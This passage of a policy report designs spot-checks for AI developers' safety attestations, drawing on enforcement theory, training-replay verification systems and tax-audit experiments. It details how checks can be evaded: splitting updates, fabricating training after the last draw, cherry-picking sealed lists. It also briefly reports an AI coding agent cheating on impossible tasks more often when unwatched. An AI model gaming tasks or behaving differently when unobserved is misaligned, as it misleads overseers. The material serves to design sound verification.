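Under this scheme, the firm still violates when it is in the lenient group, which is a serious weakness for safety attestations. With these numbers, it would spend about 31% of its time in the watched group and comply only then. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that having two groups provides no advantage if the goal is full compliance. A firm that intends to comply in both groups has no reason to fear closer inspection, so the expected fine in the lenient group must exceed the cost of complying, just as it would with only one group. With a fine of 50 and a compliance cost of 200, even constant inspection would not be enough.

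Friesen also found a way to reach partial compliance with fewer inspections. The agency moves firms into the watched group at random, inspects only that group, and releases any firm that passes. With the same compliance cost and a maximum fine of 300, this would require inspections in about 9% of periods to achieve 31% compliance, compared with 29% of periods in Cason and Gangadharan's version, which they did not design to minimise inspections. However, Friesen's scheme cannot achieve high compliance when compliance is expensive.

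Watching repeat offenders more closely seems to work in practice. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated a model of the EPA's air pollution rules, under which repeat offenders face high fines and "high priority violator" status. In the model, without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same fines, or keeping damage the same would take fines about six times as high. A verifier of AI attestations could do the same for late filings and careless records, where partial compliance may be acceptable. For falsification, the ordinary checking rate has to satisfy the λdR rule by itself.

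Developers also need a way out of the watched group. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a harsher scheme with a third group that a firm can never leave. This scheme greatly reduces violations if inspections are always accurate. But if honest firms sometimes fail inspections by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the agency has to inspect all of them in every period.

### Tips, incidents and system changes

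A trigger from outside the schedule can replace some random checks if falsification makes it more likely. Suppose that falsification leads to a whistleblower's tip at a rate of w per year, and that a check after a tip exposes the falsification with probability d_w. The rule becomes:

(λ × d + w × d_w) × R ≥ g

With a $200 million sanction and no tips, the verifier needs 0.31 random checks a year to deter the fictional developer. If tips arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year and lead to detection 90% of the time, 0.17 random checks a year are enough. But if the developer then silences its staff, the expected sanction falls to $22 million a year and falsification becomes profitable again. A verifier should therefore rely on tips only as far as the developer cannot prevent them.

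Checks triggered by incidents are a weaker deterrent, because a false safety claim may go years without causing an incident, and the check comes only after the harm. They can also discourage incident reporting if every report leads to an inspection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that developers would have to notify evaluators when a trigger occurs, and that the two sides may then disagree about whether it warrants a new review. It would be safer to use triggers that outsiders can see, such as a public release or a customer's complaint, and to let the verifier alone decide whether to act.

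A system change is the natural trigger for catching outdated attestations, but the developer chooses when to make the change, so it has as much time to prepare as it would for a fixed date. It may also avoid the trigger. For example, if a check follows any update that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, a developer can release two updates of 6% each instead of one of 12%.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates this kind of behaviour with firms that face an enforcement threshold. When firms could calculate the threshold precisely rather than having to interpret an ambiguous rule, conduct near it rose by 12% and harm to consumers rose by 15%. Moving the threshold over time reduced the harm but did not reliably stop firms from searching for it. Because these results come from a simulation, their direction is more informative than the percentages.

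To discourage developers from splitting a large update to avoid a check, the verifier could add up all updates since the last check, or make the chance of a check proportional to the size of the update. If the chance is 5% for each percentage point of compute, a 12% update has a 60% chance of leading to a check and two 6% updates have a 30% chance each. The average number of checks is 0.6 either way, so the developer gains little by splitting the update. Vague triggers are not a good solution, because honest developers need to know what to report.

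### When more checks only add work

After paying a sanction, a developer may falsify again in a form that the verifier doesn't yet recognise. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model this as a game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology. If the regulator detects and punishes a violation, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. The game has three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, violates until the regulator first recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning the violation indefinitely.

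A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that falsification earns $40 million a year, each detection costs the developer $8 million, and a redesign costs $2 million and takes effect immediately. Each new version then costs the developer $10 million. With one detection a year, a version earns $40 million before the verifier finds it, so the developer keeps redesigning. With three detections a year, a version earns about $13 million, which still covers its cost. The verifier handles three times as many cases, but the developer still falsifies all year round. The developer gives up after the first detection only if the rate is above four a year. Above five a year, it never starts, because even the original version, which needs no redesign, earns less than the $8 million sanction.

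Jin and colleagues likewise find that below a certain threshold, more intensive monitoring may increase the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. A small increase in an inadequate checking budget may therefore fail to reduce harm. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply. In the simple calculation, cutting the cost of a redesign from $2 million to $500,000 raises the number of detections needed to stop the redesigns from 4 to 4.7 a year. A larger sanction lowers the threshold. At $38 million per detection, one detection a year is enough to stop the redesigns even at the original cost.

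AI can help the verifier too, but Jin and colleagues warn that when people review what it flags, its false alarms matter as much as its ability to detect violations. Suppose 10,000 records arrive each month, ten of them are false, and staff can review 110. A tool that flags nine of the false records and 1% of the honest ones produces about 109 flags, so staff can review them all and find the nine. A tool that flags all ten false records and 5% of the honest ones produces about 510 flags. If staff review 110 of these at random, they find only about two of the false records.

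## Technical tests of spot-checks on AI training and records

The calculations so far assume that a verifier can recognise a false record and that the developer cannot influence the sample. In 2026, several research groups built spot-check systems and tested how far these assumptions hold. Most of the systems check how a developer trained a model, so they could support attestations that the model received a certain kind of safety training or that its training used only the declared data.

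### Re-running random segments of training

A verifier can't check a training run by repeating it and comparing the results, because two honest runs that start from different random values produce different models. A short stretch of training is easier to check. If the verifier starts from the same saved copy of the model and uses the same data in the same order, it should get almost exactly the same result. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, apply this idea to scientific research:

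1. The scientist publishes a plan that fixes the data, the model's design and the training procedure.
2. During training, the scientist saves the model at the start and end of every 50-step segment, along with the order of the data, and publishes hashes of these files.
3. The verifier draws ten segments at random and re-runs each one from its saved starting point.
4. The verifier rejects the run if any result is too far from the scientist's saved end point, relative to how much the model changed during the segment.

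Graphics processors (GPUs) do not always round numbers the same way, so even honest segments may not match exactly. The verifier therefore trains its own reference model to find out how large a difference is normal.

In one test, simulated cheaters trained for only part of the run. For the rest, they copied their last genuine statistics with some noise added and kept resubmitting their last genuine saved model. If a share s of the run is fabricated, the chance that ten random segments all miss the fabricated part is at most (1 − s)^10. The measured ranges below cover three kinds of model, with 45 fabricated runs for each.

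| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted pass rate (at most) | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, the verifier drew no fabricated segment. This should have happened in about 30% of the 45 runs but happened in 47%, probably by bad luck. In the other run that passed, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped. The first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine, so the result was close enough to pass.

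To catch 95% of runs that are 10% fabricated, a verifier needs to check 29 segments, because 0.9 to the 29th power is just under 5%. Re-running them would take one to four seconds for these models. But the whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mainly because of the reference model.

The verifier also uses the reference model to build a statistical test for odd patterns in the scientist's training statistics. Re-running segments worked just as well without this test for two kinds of model, and slightly better without it for the third. None of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried could distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones much better than chance, because the fabricated statistics were near-copies of genuine ones. It therefore seems better to use a limited budget to re-run more segments, although the verifier would still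 need some honest training to set the tolerance.

A scientist could cheat the system by submitting segments from one run and the finished model from another. To prevent this, the verifier has to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the submitted model. The tests were also limited to very small models, with at most about 500,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

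### Checks on larger models

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested a similar method on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, using language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one 100-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model, they planted two false reports and a skipped update. The verifier checked ten steps chosen at random and found one of the false reports, which gave the size of a model update as zero when it was about 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363 seconds.

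In separate tests, Xia and colleagues re-ran 2,100 training steps and reproduced every one exactly, so a verifier doesn't always need a tolerance for differences. But exact replay requires the same type of processor and the same software as the original run. It also requires settings that slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, and the developer faces this slowdown however few steps the verifier checks.

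A tolerance for small differences in results lets the verifier use different hardware. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest results varied across ten types of GPU and rejected only larger differences. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to change the model's behaviour while staying within the tolerance. Honest segments failed the check less than 0.5% of the time, or up to 1.1% when the tolerance was set using a different dataset. Checking added about 14% to the computation in their test on a language model.

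Su and colleagues also require the company that does the training to pay a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. Honesty pays better than cheating when:

(detection probability − false rejection rate) × (payment + deposit) > cost saved by cheating + (1 − detection probability) × other gains from cheating

Suppose a job pays $1 million, cheating saves $400,000 and brings no other gain, and the detection probability is 10%. The deposit must exceed $3.2 million if the false rejection rate is 0.5%, and $7 million if it is 5%.

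All of these checks require the verifier to see the model, which a developer may refuse to allow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AFTUNE that does not require this access. AFTUNE divides training into blocks that each cover a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The client chooses which blocks to check, and secure hardware on the developer's side re-runs them and reports only whether the results match. Each block is small enough to fit in the secure hardware's memory, which could not hold a whole large model.

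For an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the necessary records made training 18% to 36% slower and took 131 to 201 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds. This overhead seems acceptable for a short fine-tuning job, but the storage would be a serious problem for a long training run.

### When tampering is rare

The chance of detection depends heavily on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculated it for several kinds of cheating on the 8-billion-parameter model:

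| Cheating | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping 25% of training steps | 5%, at random | 87% |
| Corrupting 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 36% |
| Corrupting 10% of the training data | 10%, all where data enter the model | 98% |
| Altering 10% of the parameters at one step | 50%, at random | 50% |

Skipping a step affects every block that covers it, so even a small sample is likely to expose a developer that skips many steps. Altering parameters at a single step may affect only one block, in which case the chance of detection equals the sampling rate.

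Concentrating checks where data enter the model works well against corrupted data, but only if the developer doesn't know about it, because a developer that knows can tamper elsewhere. Xia and colleagues directed most checks at steps with unusual reported statistics. This reduced audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheat had changed the learning rate, which often showed up in the statistics. But it increased audit time by 38% when the cheat had skipped updates, because none of the skipped steps looked unusual enough. They also chose the sample sizes knowing where the violations were, which a real verifier would not know. The developer writes the statistics, so it could also make false steps look ordinary. A verifier should therefore keep enough purely random checks to deter falsification by themselves.

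Random checks take much more work as tampering becomes rarer. A verifier following Liu and Tsai's rule has to open nearly all the units when looking for a single altered one. Even a tiny change can affect a model's output. Liu and Tsai made a language model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers that represent one word.

The full recomputation that Liu and Tsai recommend is practical for the process they studied, compressing a finished model into a smaller file, because it involves no training. But the verifier needs the exact software settings, and none of the 198 popular collections of compressed models that they examined recorded these in full. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. An attestation about a compressed model should therefore include these settings, so that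 a verifier can recompute the whole file instead of relying on a weak spot-check.

### Sealing records before the draw

SciCheck's detection formula holds only if the scientist submits the whole run before learning any of the segments the verifier has drawn to check. But the system is designed to reveal the draws after each pass through the training data. The scientist publishes that pass's hashes, learns which of its segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the rest. This reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but it also lets the scientist count the draws and know, after the tenth and last, that nobody will check the rest of the run.

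On average, the last of ten random draws falls about 91% of the way through a run. A scientist who trains honestly until then can fabricate the remaining 9% without risk. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out this weakness but did not test it, because their simulated cheats ignored the draws. One solution is to seal the whole run before drawing anything, which requires storing every saved model until the end. Another is to check each segment independently with the same probability, so that no one can predict later checks from earlier ones.

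AFTUNE has a similar weakness if the client starts checking during training. The developer can see when the secure hardware is active, and may learn from this how often the client checks and which blocks it tends to choose. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend that clients wait until training is over to start checking, whenever possible.

Sealing the records first does not help if the developer can influence the draw. NoCherry, the sampling protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, takes the draw out of both sides' hands:

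1. The developer computes a hash of each record, combined with a secret random number so that nobody can identify the record by guessing. It signs the list of hashes, along with the sampling rate and an agreed name for the audit.
2. It sends the list to several independent servers. Each server notes the time and refuses the list if it arrives too late.
3. A few seconds later, a public randomness beacon publishes the number that determines the sample. The beacon is a network of computers that jointly produce an unpredictable number every three seconds.
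4. The servers issue signed receipts, and the developer reveals the chosen records. Anyone can check that these are the right records and that they match the hashes. A record that the developer fails to produce counts as a failure.

These steps alone do not prevent the trick described earlier, in which the developer seals several versions of the list and shows the verifier only one with a clean sample. Changing the order of the records is enough to create a new version. With 1,000 records, ten of them false, and a sample of 100, a single draw misses all the false records 35% of the time. With five versions, the chance that at least one draw misses them is:

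1 − 0.653^5 = 0.88

The developer then shows the verifier only the version that passed. This would severely weaken deterrence for the fictional developer, which loses its $40 million gain and pays a $600 million sanction if caught. To deter it, the verifier needs to check about 10% of attestations with one draw and 53% with five hidden draws. With seven, even checking every attestation would not be enough. Karamuk and colleagues' software prepares a list of 100,000 records in a fraction of a second, so a developer can produce extra versions with almost no delay.

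To prevent this, each server accepts only one list under each name, and the verifier requires receipts from a set of servers that it chose in advance. One honest server in the set is enough to stop the developer from getting two complete sets of receipts. But the developer sees the sample before the verifier does, so it could abandon a bad draw, blame a faulty server and try again under a new name. The verifier therefore has to ask the servers directly what they registered. If they hold a list under the agreed name, the verifier audits that list, and the developer fails if it cannot complete the audit. This rule is strict, because a server fault can also make an honest developer fail.

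These rules do not limit a developer that can invent new names and identities. A regulator could solve this easily by assigning one name to each attestation and ignoring any others.

Karamuk and colleagues tested the protocol with a live beacon and three servers on a local network. When the developer's list did not specify which of the beacon's numbers to use and took three seconds to reach all the servers, the servers disagreed about the sample in every trial. When the list specified the number, all 807 accepted submissions used the right one. The researchers have not yet reported results from real institutions.

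### A simulation of 12 audit rounds

A verifier must also decide when to check and whether to announce the dates. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a score in each of 12 rounds. In some rounds, an auditor learns the true score and flags the report if the reported score differs from it by more than the margin of error. For a score near 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points if the report covers 1,000 cases and about 10 points if it covers 100.

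Burnat and Davidson tested several ways of cheating, three of which appear below. In each, the company overstates its score by five points. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged a report.

| Audit policy | Company always cheats | Company cheats only when it expects no audit | Company cheats using a small sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One announced audit | 5.0 | never | never |
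| Every third round, announced | 2.0 | never | never |
| Four random rounds, announced | 1.3 | never | never |
| Four random rounds, kept secret | 1.3 | 2.1 | not tested |
| Every third round, announced, minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | never | 2.0 |
| Two announced audits, then every round after a gap above 4 points | 4.0 | never | never |

Choosing the audit dates at random did not help when the company learned them in advance. When the dates were secret, the same number of audits caught the company in all 30 runs. The company tried to guess which four rounds would be audited and reported honestly in those, but it could escape only by guessing all four correctly, which had a 1 in 495 chance.

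Secret dates alone would not stop a company with a small sample from overstating its result by five points, because the overstatement stays within the wider margin of error. A minimum sample size stops this, but it also penalises honest companies with few cases to report. For safety tests, a better rule is to fix the number of test runs in the attestation beforehand. Combining such a rule with secret dates seems sensible, though Burnat and Davidson did not test the two together.

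Escalation performed poorly. When the company always cheated, the auditor checked eight rounds instead of four but took longer to catch the company because the first audit came later. When the company used a small sample, the auditor noticed the gap and checked every later round, but still never flagged a violation. When the company cheated only between the announced audits, the auditor saw no gap and never escalated. Escalation therefore works only if the ordinary checks can detect the problem.

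More audits also led to more false alarms. When honest reports contained ordinary sampling error, each audit flagged about 5% of them, and four audits flagged 17% to 20% of honest companies at least once. A stricter standard of evidence reduced that share to between 4% and 7%. But under the stricter standard, an auditor who checked every third round took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that reported the best of five estimates.

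The simulation cannot show how often real developers would cheat or whether these audits would deter them, because the simulated companies follow fixed rules, gain nothing from cheating and pay no fines. Burnat and Davidson also chose the five-point overstatement so that the small-sample trick would work. The results are therefore useful for finding weaknesses in an audit policy but not for setting a checking rate.

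The tests on training runs have a similar problem, because the researchers wrote the forgeries themselves. Nguyen and colleagues tried only one method of fabrication, and they cite earlier work in which forgers produced training records that passed this kind of check at a lower cost than honest training. A developer with $40 million at stake could afford to look for such methods, so the measured detection rates are probably optimistic. On the other hand, real falsification usually needs the cooperation of employees, who may refuse or report it, and none of these tests account for that possibility.

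## Laboratory experiments on audits and honesty

The simulated companies in Burnat and Davidson's benchmark followed fixed rules and gained nothing by cheating. In laboratory experiments, people decide whether to cheat, and they keep the money if nobody catches them. Most of these experiments are about tax.

### The standard tax game

In 1978, Friedland, Maital and Rutenberg gave 15 Israeli psychology students salary slips, asked them to report their income and pay tax on it, and audited some reports at random. Researchers have since published well over 130 papers on similar games. Each participant receives or earns some money, usually learns the tax rate, the audit probability and the fine, and decides how much income to report. If an audit finds unreported income, the participant pays the missing tax plus the fine. The game usually lasts several rounds, and how much real money participants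 take home depends on what they have left.

Alm and Malézieux (2020), in *40 Years of Tax Evasion Games*, pooled the original data from 70 of these papers, covering 16,467 participants and 256,801 decisions. The average audit probability was 20%, and the average fine was twice the evaded tax, on top of the tax itself. At those settings, evading one euro of tax costs 60 cents on average (a 20% chance of losing three euros), so someone who cared only about average earnings would report nothing. Participants reported an average of 65% of their income. About 45% of reports were fully honest and 19% declared no income at all.

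Higher audit probabilities and higher fines both made full honesty more common. Alm and Malézieux give the effects as coefficients in a statistical model, which can be converted roughly into percentages:

| Change from the average settings | Average cost of evading €1 | Fully honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0.60 | 45% |
| Audit probability rises from 20% to 27% | €0.80 | 49% |
| Fine rises from two to three times the evaded tax | €0.80 | 49% |
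| Audit probability rises from 20% to 33% | €1.00 | 53% |

Higher audit probability and higher fines deter evasion about equally when they add the same amount to its average cost, as in the second and third rows. This supports the assumption in deterrence theory that a verifier can substitute checks for penalties and vice versa, at least within the range that these experiments covered. Alm and Malézieux conclude that audits deter much more strongly than fines, but their two coefficients are in different units. One unit of audit probability is the whole step from no audits to certain audits, while one unit of fine is an extra fine equal to the evaded tax.

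At the 33% audit probability in the last row, evasion stops being profitable on average, but by this estimate nearly half of reports would still be partly or wholly false. People respond gradually, as they did in Cason and Gangadharan's test of Harrington's scheme, rather than suddenly becoming honest at the calculated threshold. This gives a verifier another reason to check more often than the minimum.

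The effect of higher audit probability on people who continue to evade is unclear. In Alm and Malézieux's main analysis, each 10-percentage-point rise in audit probability was associated with evaders declaring about 3 percentage points less of their income. This may partly be because mild evaders become honest first, so the remaining evaders are the bolder ones. The association also changed direction in two of their other analyses, so it is weak evidence that audits lead persistent evaders to cheat more.

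Participants' attitudes to risk were poor predictors of their honesty. In theory, people who dislike risk should evade less, but the correlation between honesty and risk aversion was −0.02 on the most common test and up to 0.20 on the others. It would therefore be unwise to check a developer less often because its managers seem cautious.

Some experiments also tested amnesties, which let participants pay evaded tax from earlier rounds without a fine. In a 1990 experiment by Alm, McKee and Beck, participants who expected an amnesty reported less income. This fits the earlier argument that a developer that confesses should lose at least what it gained by falsifying.

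### Audits aimed at suspicious reports

Most tax games audit reports at random, but a tax office can also target the ones that look too low. *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2009) describes two early tests. Collins and Plumlee (1991) compared random audits with a rule under which only the people who made the two lowest payments faced an audit, and found that participants were least honest under random audits. Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) found that a cut-off rule aimed at low reports worked better than either random selection or auditing a person's other years after catching them.

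Alm and Malézieux used pooled data to compare four kinds of targeted audit with random audits, and only two kinds did significantly better. The most successful rule based each person's audit probability on their estimated chance of evading. It raised the share of fully honest reports by about 52 percentage points, though this figure comes from a single dataset of 714 participants. Cut-off rules did no better than random audits, but only two datasets included them.

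A version of Collins and Plumlee's rule for safety attestations would check the two most favourable results among similar models. A developer could not stay just below a published threshold, because the threshold would depend on what its rivals reported. But there are only a few leading developers, so they might coordinate their reports, and the one with the safest model would be checked nearly every time. A verifier could reduce both problems by setting a minimum rate of random checks and using the ranking only to add more.

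### Honesty just after an audit

In 2006, Luigi Mittone reported that participants became much less honest immediately after an audit. Mittone called this the "bomb crater" effect. Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger explain in *Misperception of chance and loss repair* (2007) that the name comes from soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought another bomb was unlikely to hit the same spot soon.

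There are two main explanations. Participants may wrongly believe that a second audit is unlikely so soon after the first, even though the probability is the same in every round. Or they may be trying to win back what they lost in fines.

Kastlunger and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with 120 business students in Trento, Italy. In each of 60 rounds, every student received 1,000 units of experimental money and owed 200 in tax. The researchers told them that the audit probability was 15% and that anyone caught would pay the evaded tax plus a fine of three times that amount. Every student faced nine audits, but the timing varied between groups.

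In the group with randomly timed audits, students had reported honestly in 110 of the 270 audited rounds. Although they had no fine to recover, they paid less tax in the next round in 58 of those 110 cases (53%), and paid none in 34. When an audit caught an evader, the student paid less in the next round in only 59 of 160 cases (37%). Kastlunger and colleagues therefore favour the first explanation. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because students who have paid in full can only pay the same or less, and evaders who have paid nothing have no room to pay less. Still, recovering losses cannot be the whole explanation, since honest students also cut their payments.

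Kastlunger and colleagues also found some evidence for loss recovery, since larger fines were associated with lower payments in the next round (a correlation of −0.47). But they calculated the correlation only for the 59 cases in which an evader then paid less. An evader with a large fine had already paid little tax, so a further cut left an even smaller payment. This could produce a negative correlation whatever the evader's motive.

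A better test came from two groups that had their first three audits in consecutive rounds and two more consecutive audits later. If the students cheated because they thought a second audit was unlikely, this experience should have corrected that belief. It seems to have done so, because they were more likely to be honest just after an audit than at other times. In a second experiment with 60 students, starting with two consecutive audits was enough to prevent the fall in honesty.

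A verifier should therefore sometimes return soon after a check. Random checks at a constant rate will occasionally produce a quick return, but at one check every ten years most developers would never experience one. The verifier could schedule a few deliberately and publish that they happened. Alm and Malézieux note that studies of real taxpayers have generally found little or no fall in honesty after an audit, so this precaution should get only a small part of the budget.

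Another group in Trento faced an audit in every second round from round 2 to round 18. These students soon worked out the pattern and timed their evasion to avoid the audits. They paid an average of 7,963 units in tax and fines over the whole game, compared with about 9,620 in the other three groups. All four groups had the same number of audits, so the predictable timing made the audits less effective.

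Payments also depended more on the audits students had experienced than on the announced probability. In one group, all nine audits took place in the first 20 rounds. Average payments peaked in rounds 11 to 20, at 144 of the 200 units due, then fell to 71 in the last ten rounds, although nobody had told the students that the audits were over. In the second experiment, the researchers moved one of the nine audits to round 31, and payments did not fall significantly until the last ten rounds. An initial period of strict checking may therefore have a lasting effect, but only if some checks continue.

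The quality of an audit matters as well as its timing. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied how much of the hidden income an audit found. Effective audits made participants more honest afterwards, and ineffective ones made them less honest. An AI developer whose forgery survives a check has likewise learned that the verifier can't recognise it. Developers could learn from frequent weak checks how to cheat without being caught, which is a good reason to improve a poor test before using it more often.

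### Experiments with human inspectors

In the tax games above, the researchers set the audit probability. Inspection games instead use human inspectors, who can check less when they expect to find nothing. In theory, a higher fine makes these inspectors check less and leaves the amount of cheating unchanged.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with 196 participants over 30 rounds. Half could steal from each other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half were inspectors, who could pay 5 points to check one potential thief and received 10 if they caught a theft. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. In equilibrium, participants would steal half the time under either fine, while the higher fine would cut the checking rate from 83% to 20%.

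According to Rauhut's 2006 presentation of the experiment, the higher fine reduced theft by about 21 percentage points and checking by about 15, far less than the predicted 63. Inspectors checked too little when the fine was low and too much when it was high, and the thieves adapted to this. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) adds that participants learned only slowly.

Higher fines may therefore deter falsification even without a binding audit policy, but only because inspectors are slow to cut back on inspections. An experienced regulator under pressure to save money might cut back further than these students did, which a binding policy would prevent.

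The theory also predicts that paying inspectors more for catching thieves reduces theft without increasing checks. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 participants. Theft fell as predicted, but inspectors also checked more. This supports the earlier advice to set the verifier's rewards along with the fine, provided the rewards do not encourage false accusations.

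Another experiment, in which participants played employers and workers, compared penalties with rewards. When employers could use either at their own discretion, whether or not they had inspected, rewards worked better. Employers who had both options relied mainly on rewards. Copying this for safety attestations would be risky, because a bonus for a clean record would also go to developers whose forgeries nobody had found. Rewarding only developers who had passed a thorough check would be safer.

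Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied whether penalties also affect what people believe about checks, using an online experiment with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take money intended for the German Red Cross, after seeing the penalty but not the probability of detection. Another member chose that probability, from 25% to 85%, with higher levels costing more. When a participant rather than a computer had chosen the penalty, detection probabilities were higher under higher penalties. The potential takers did not expect this and gave about the same estimates of the probability whatever the penalty.

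A regulator that raises both fines and checks should therefore announce the checking rate as well as the fine. Even a notice with no stated penalty may reduce cheating. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), the AI coding agent Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks, but on only 8 of 60 when told that an AI reviewer would read its transcript.

### Students, small stakes and companies

About 91% of the decisions in Alm and Malézieux's data came from students. Among participants who evaded, students declared about 11 percentage points less of their income than non-students did. A 2015 study by Alm, Bloomquist and McKee nevertheless found that students and non-students responded similarly to policy changes. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely than the overall level of honesty to carry over to other people.

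The stakes were small. The students in Trento earned an average of €10 for about an hour, and Rauhut's participants had about €5 at stake. Alm and Malézieux cite an analysis of lying experiments in which higher stakes did not change the average amount of lying, but laboratory budgets are far smaller than the fictional developer's $40 million.

Participants may also behave honestly because the researchers seem to expect it. In a 2006 experiment by Cadsby, Maynes and Trivedi, participants reported about half of their income when the instructions invited them to choose an amount, and nearly all of it when they were told to declare it. An explicit legal duty to attest truthfully might have some of the same effect on employees. But a regulator should not rely on this instead of checks, because a company's managers may tell employees to do the opposite.

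A company can have lawyers and analysts calculate the odds, so it may be less prone than a student to believe that one audit makes another less likely. It may also notice chances to cheat profitably that students miss. Students' honesty when evasion would have been profitable is therefore a poor reason to set a checking rate below the calculated minimum. However, a manager who falsifies safety records risks prosecution and may need help from colleagues who object, whereas a student in a tax game can cheat alone, anonymously and legally.

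Companies also get far less practice with audits than the students in Trento, who went through nine in an hour. A developer checked once every ten years would need 90 years to go through as many, so it will have to learn mostly from what happens to other developers. The verifier can help by publishing the results of all its checks, including those that found nothing wrong.

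## Field experiments with tax audits, inspectors and hired auditors

Students in a tax game know researchers are watching them, and they have only a few euros at stake. In a field experiment, a real tax office or inspectorate changes how it checks some people or companies, usually chosen at random, and researchers compare their behaviour with that of the rest. The trials below involved taxpayers, village officials, drivers and factories rather than AI developers, but the penalties and the opportunities to cheat were real.

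### Facts that someone else also reports

A Danish experiment provides some of the clearest evidence on tax audits. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest.

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, by Kleven and colleagues, found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties, such as employers and banks, also reported to the government. The rate was 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Because third parties reported 95% of all income, the overall evasion rate was only about 2%. The other 5% of income accounted for 87% of the evasion that auditors detected.

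Kleven, Kreiner and Saez explain that the audit rate is a poor measure of the risk such taxpayers face, because the tax office routinely matches tax returns with third-party reports and uncovers any discrepancy. A person whose only income is a salary may therefore have almost no chance of an audit and still be almost certain to get caught for underreporting it.

The Danish researchers did not randomize whose income third parties reported, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. British evidence is less clear-cut. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) used random audits of more than 53,000 tax returns and found that third-party information about a source of income predicted how much people under-reported it, but not whether they did. Perhaps such information prevents evasion only when taxpayers expect the tax office to use it.

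For safety attestations, the equivalent would be a cloud provider that reports computing use directly to the verifier, or an outside laboratory that sends the verifier its test results before the developer publishes anything. Suppose an outside laboratory runs a random half of the fictional developer's 1,000 tests. About five of the ten failures will probably be in the laboratory's half, where the developer cannot rewrite them. If the developer rewrites the other five, the laboratory will report five failures in 500 tests and the developer will report none. If the developer were reporting honestly, a split this uneven in its favour would happen only about 3% of the time, so the verifier would have good reason to read all of the developer's transcripts.

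Matching takes little work once the reports exist, so the verifier can save its checks for facts that only the developer knows. In Denmark, an auditor who divided the work in proportion to income would have devoted 95% of the work to income that people had declared almost perfectly. The method fails if the third party depends on the developer and helps it lie, which is a serious risk with hired auditors.

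### The threat of an audit

An audit can change behaviour before it happens, because people expect it, or afterwards, because of what they learned from it. Researchers measure the first effect by sending warnings to a random group of taxpayers and comparing their tax returns with those of taxpayers who got no warning.

In 1995, the Minnesota tax authorities sent letters to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers saying that they would "closely examine" the taxpayers' upcoming returns. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod found in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* that people with low and middle incomes then increased their tax payments compared with a group that got no letter. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. Among those with no self-employment or farm income who did not pay estimated tax, the effect was not statistically significant.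 This fits the Danish results, since the threat of an audit has little effect on people who are already unable to cheat.

High earners did the opposite, and their reported income fell sharply compared with that of high earners who got no letter. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) suggests that these taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation. If an auditor will dispute the return anyway, it makes sense to start with a low figure and raise it later. The high earners were only part of a fairly small group, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible for anyone who can afford a good tax adviser.

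An AI developer that expects a long discussion with the verifier might likewise open with an attestation as favourable as its lawyers will allow. To discourage this, the verifier should judge the attestation as the developer signed it and not treat a concession made during the check as a voluntary correction.

The Danish experiment also tested the threat of audits. In its second year, the tax office wrote to random groups of people, some of whom it had audited the year before, and told them their chance of an audit was 50% or 100%. The letters increased self-reported income, and the 100% letters increased it more, as deterrence theory predicts.

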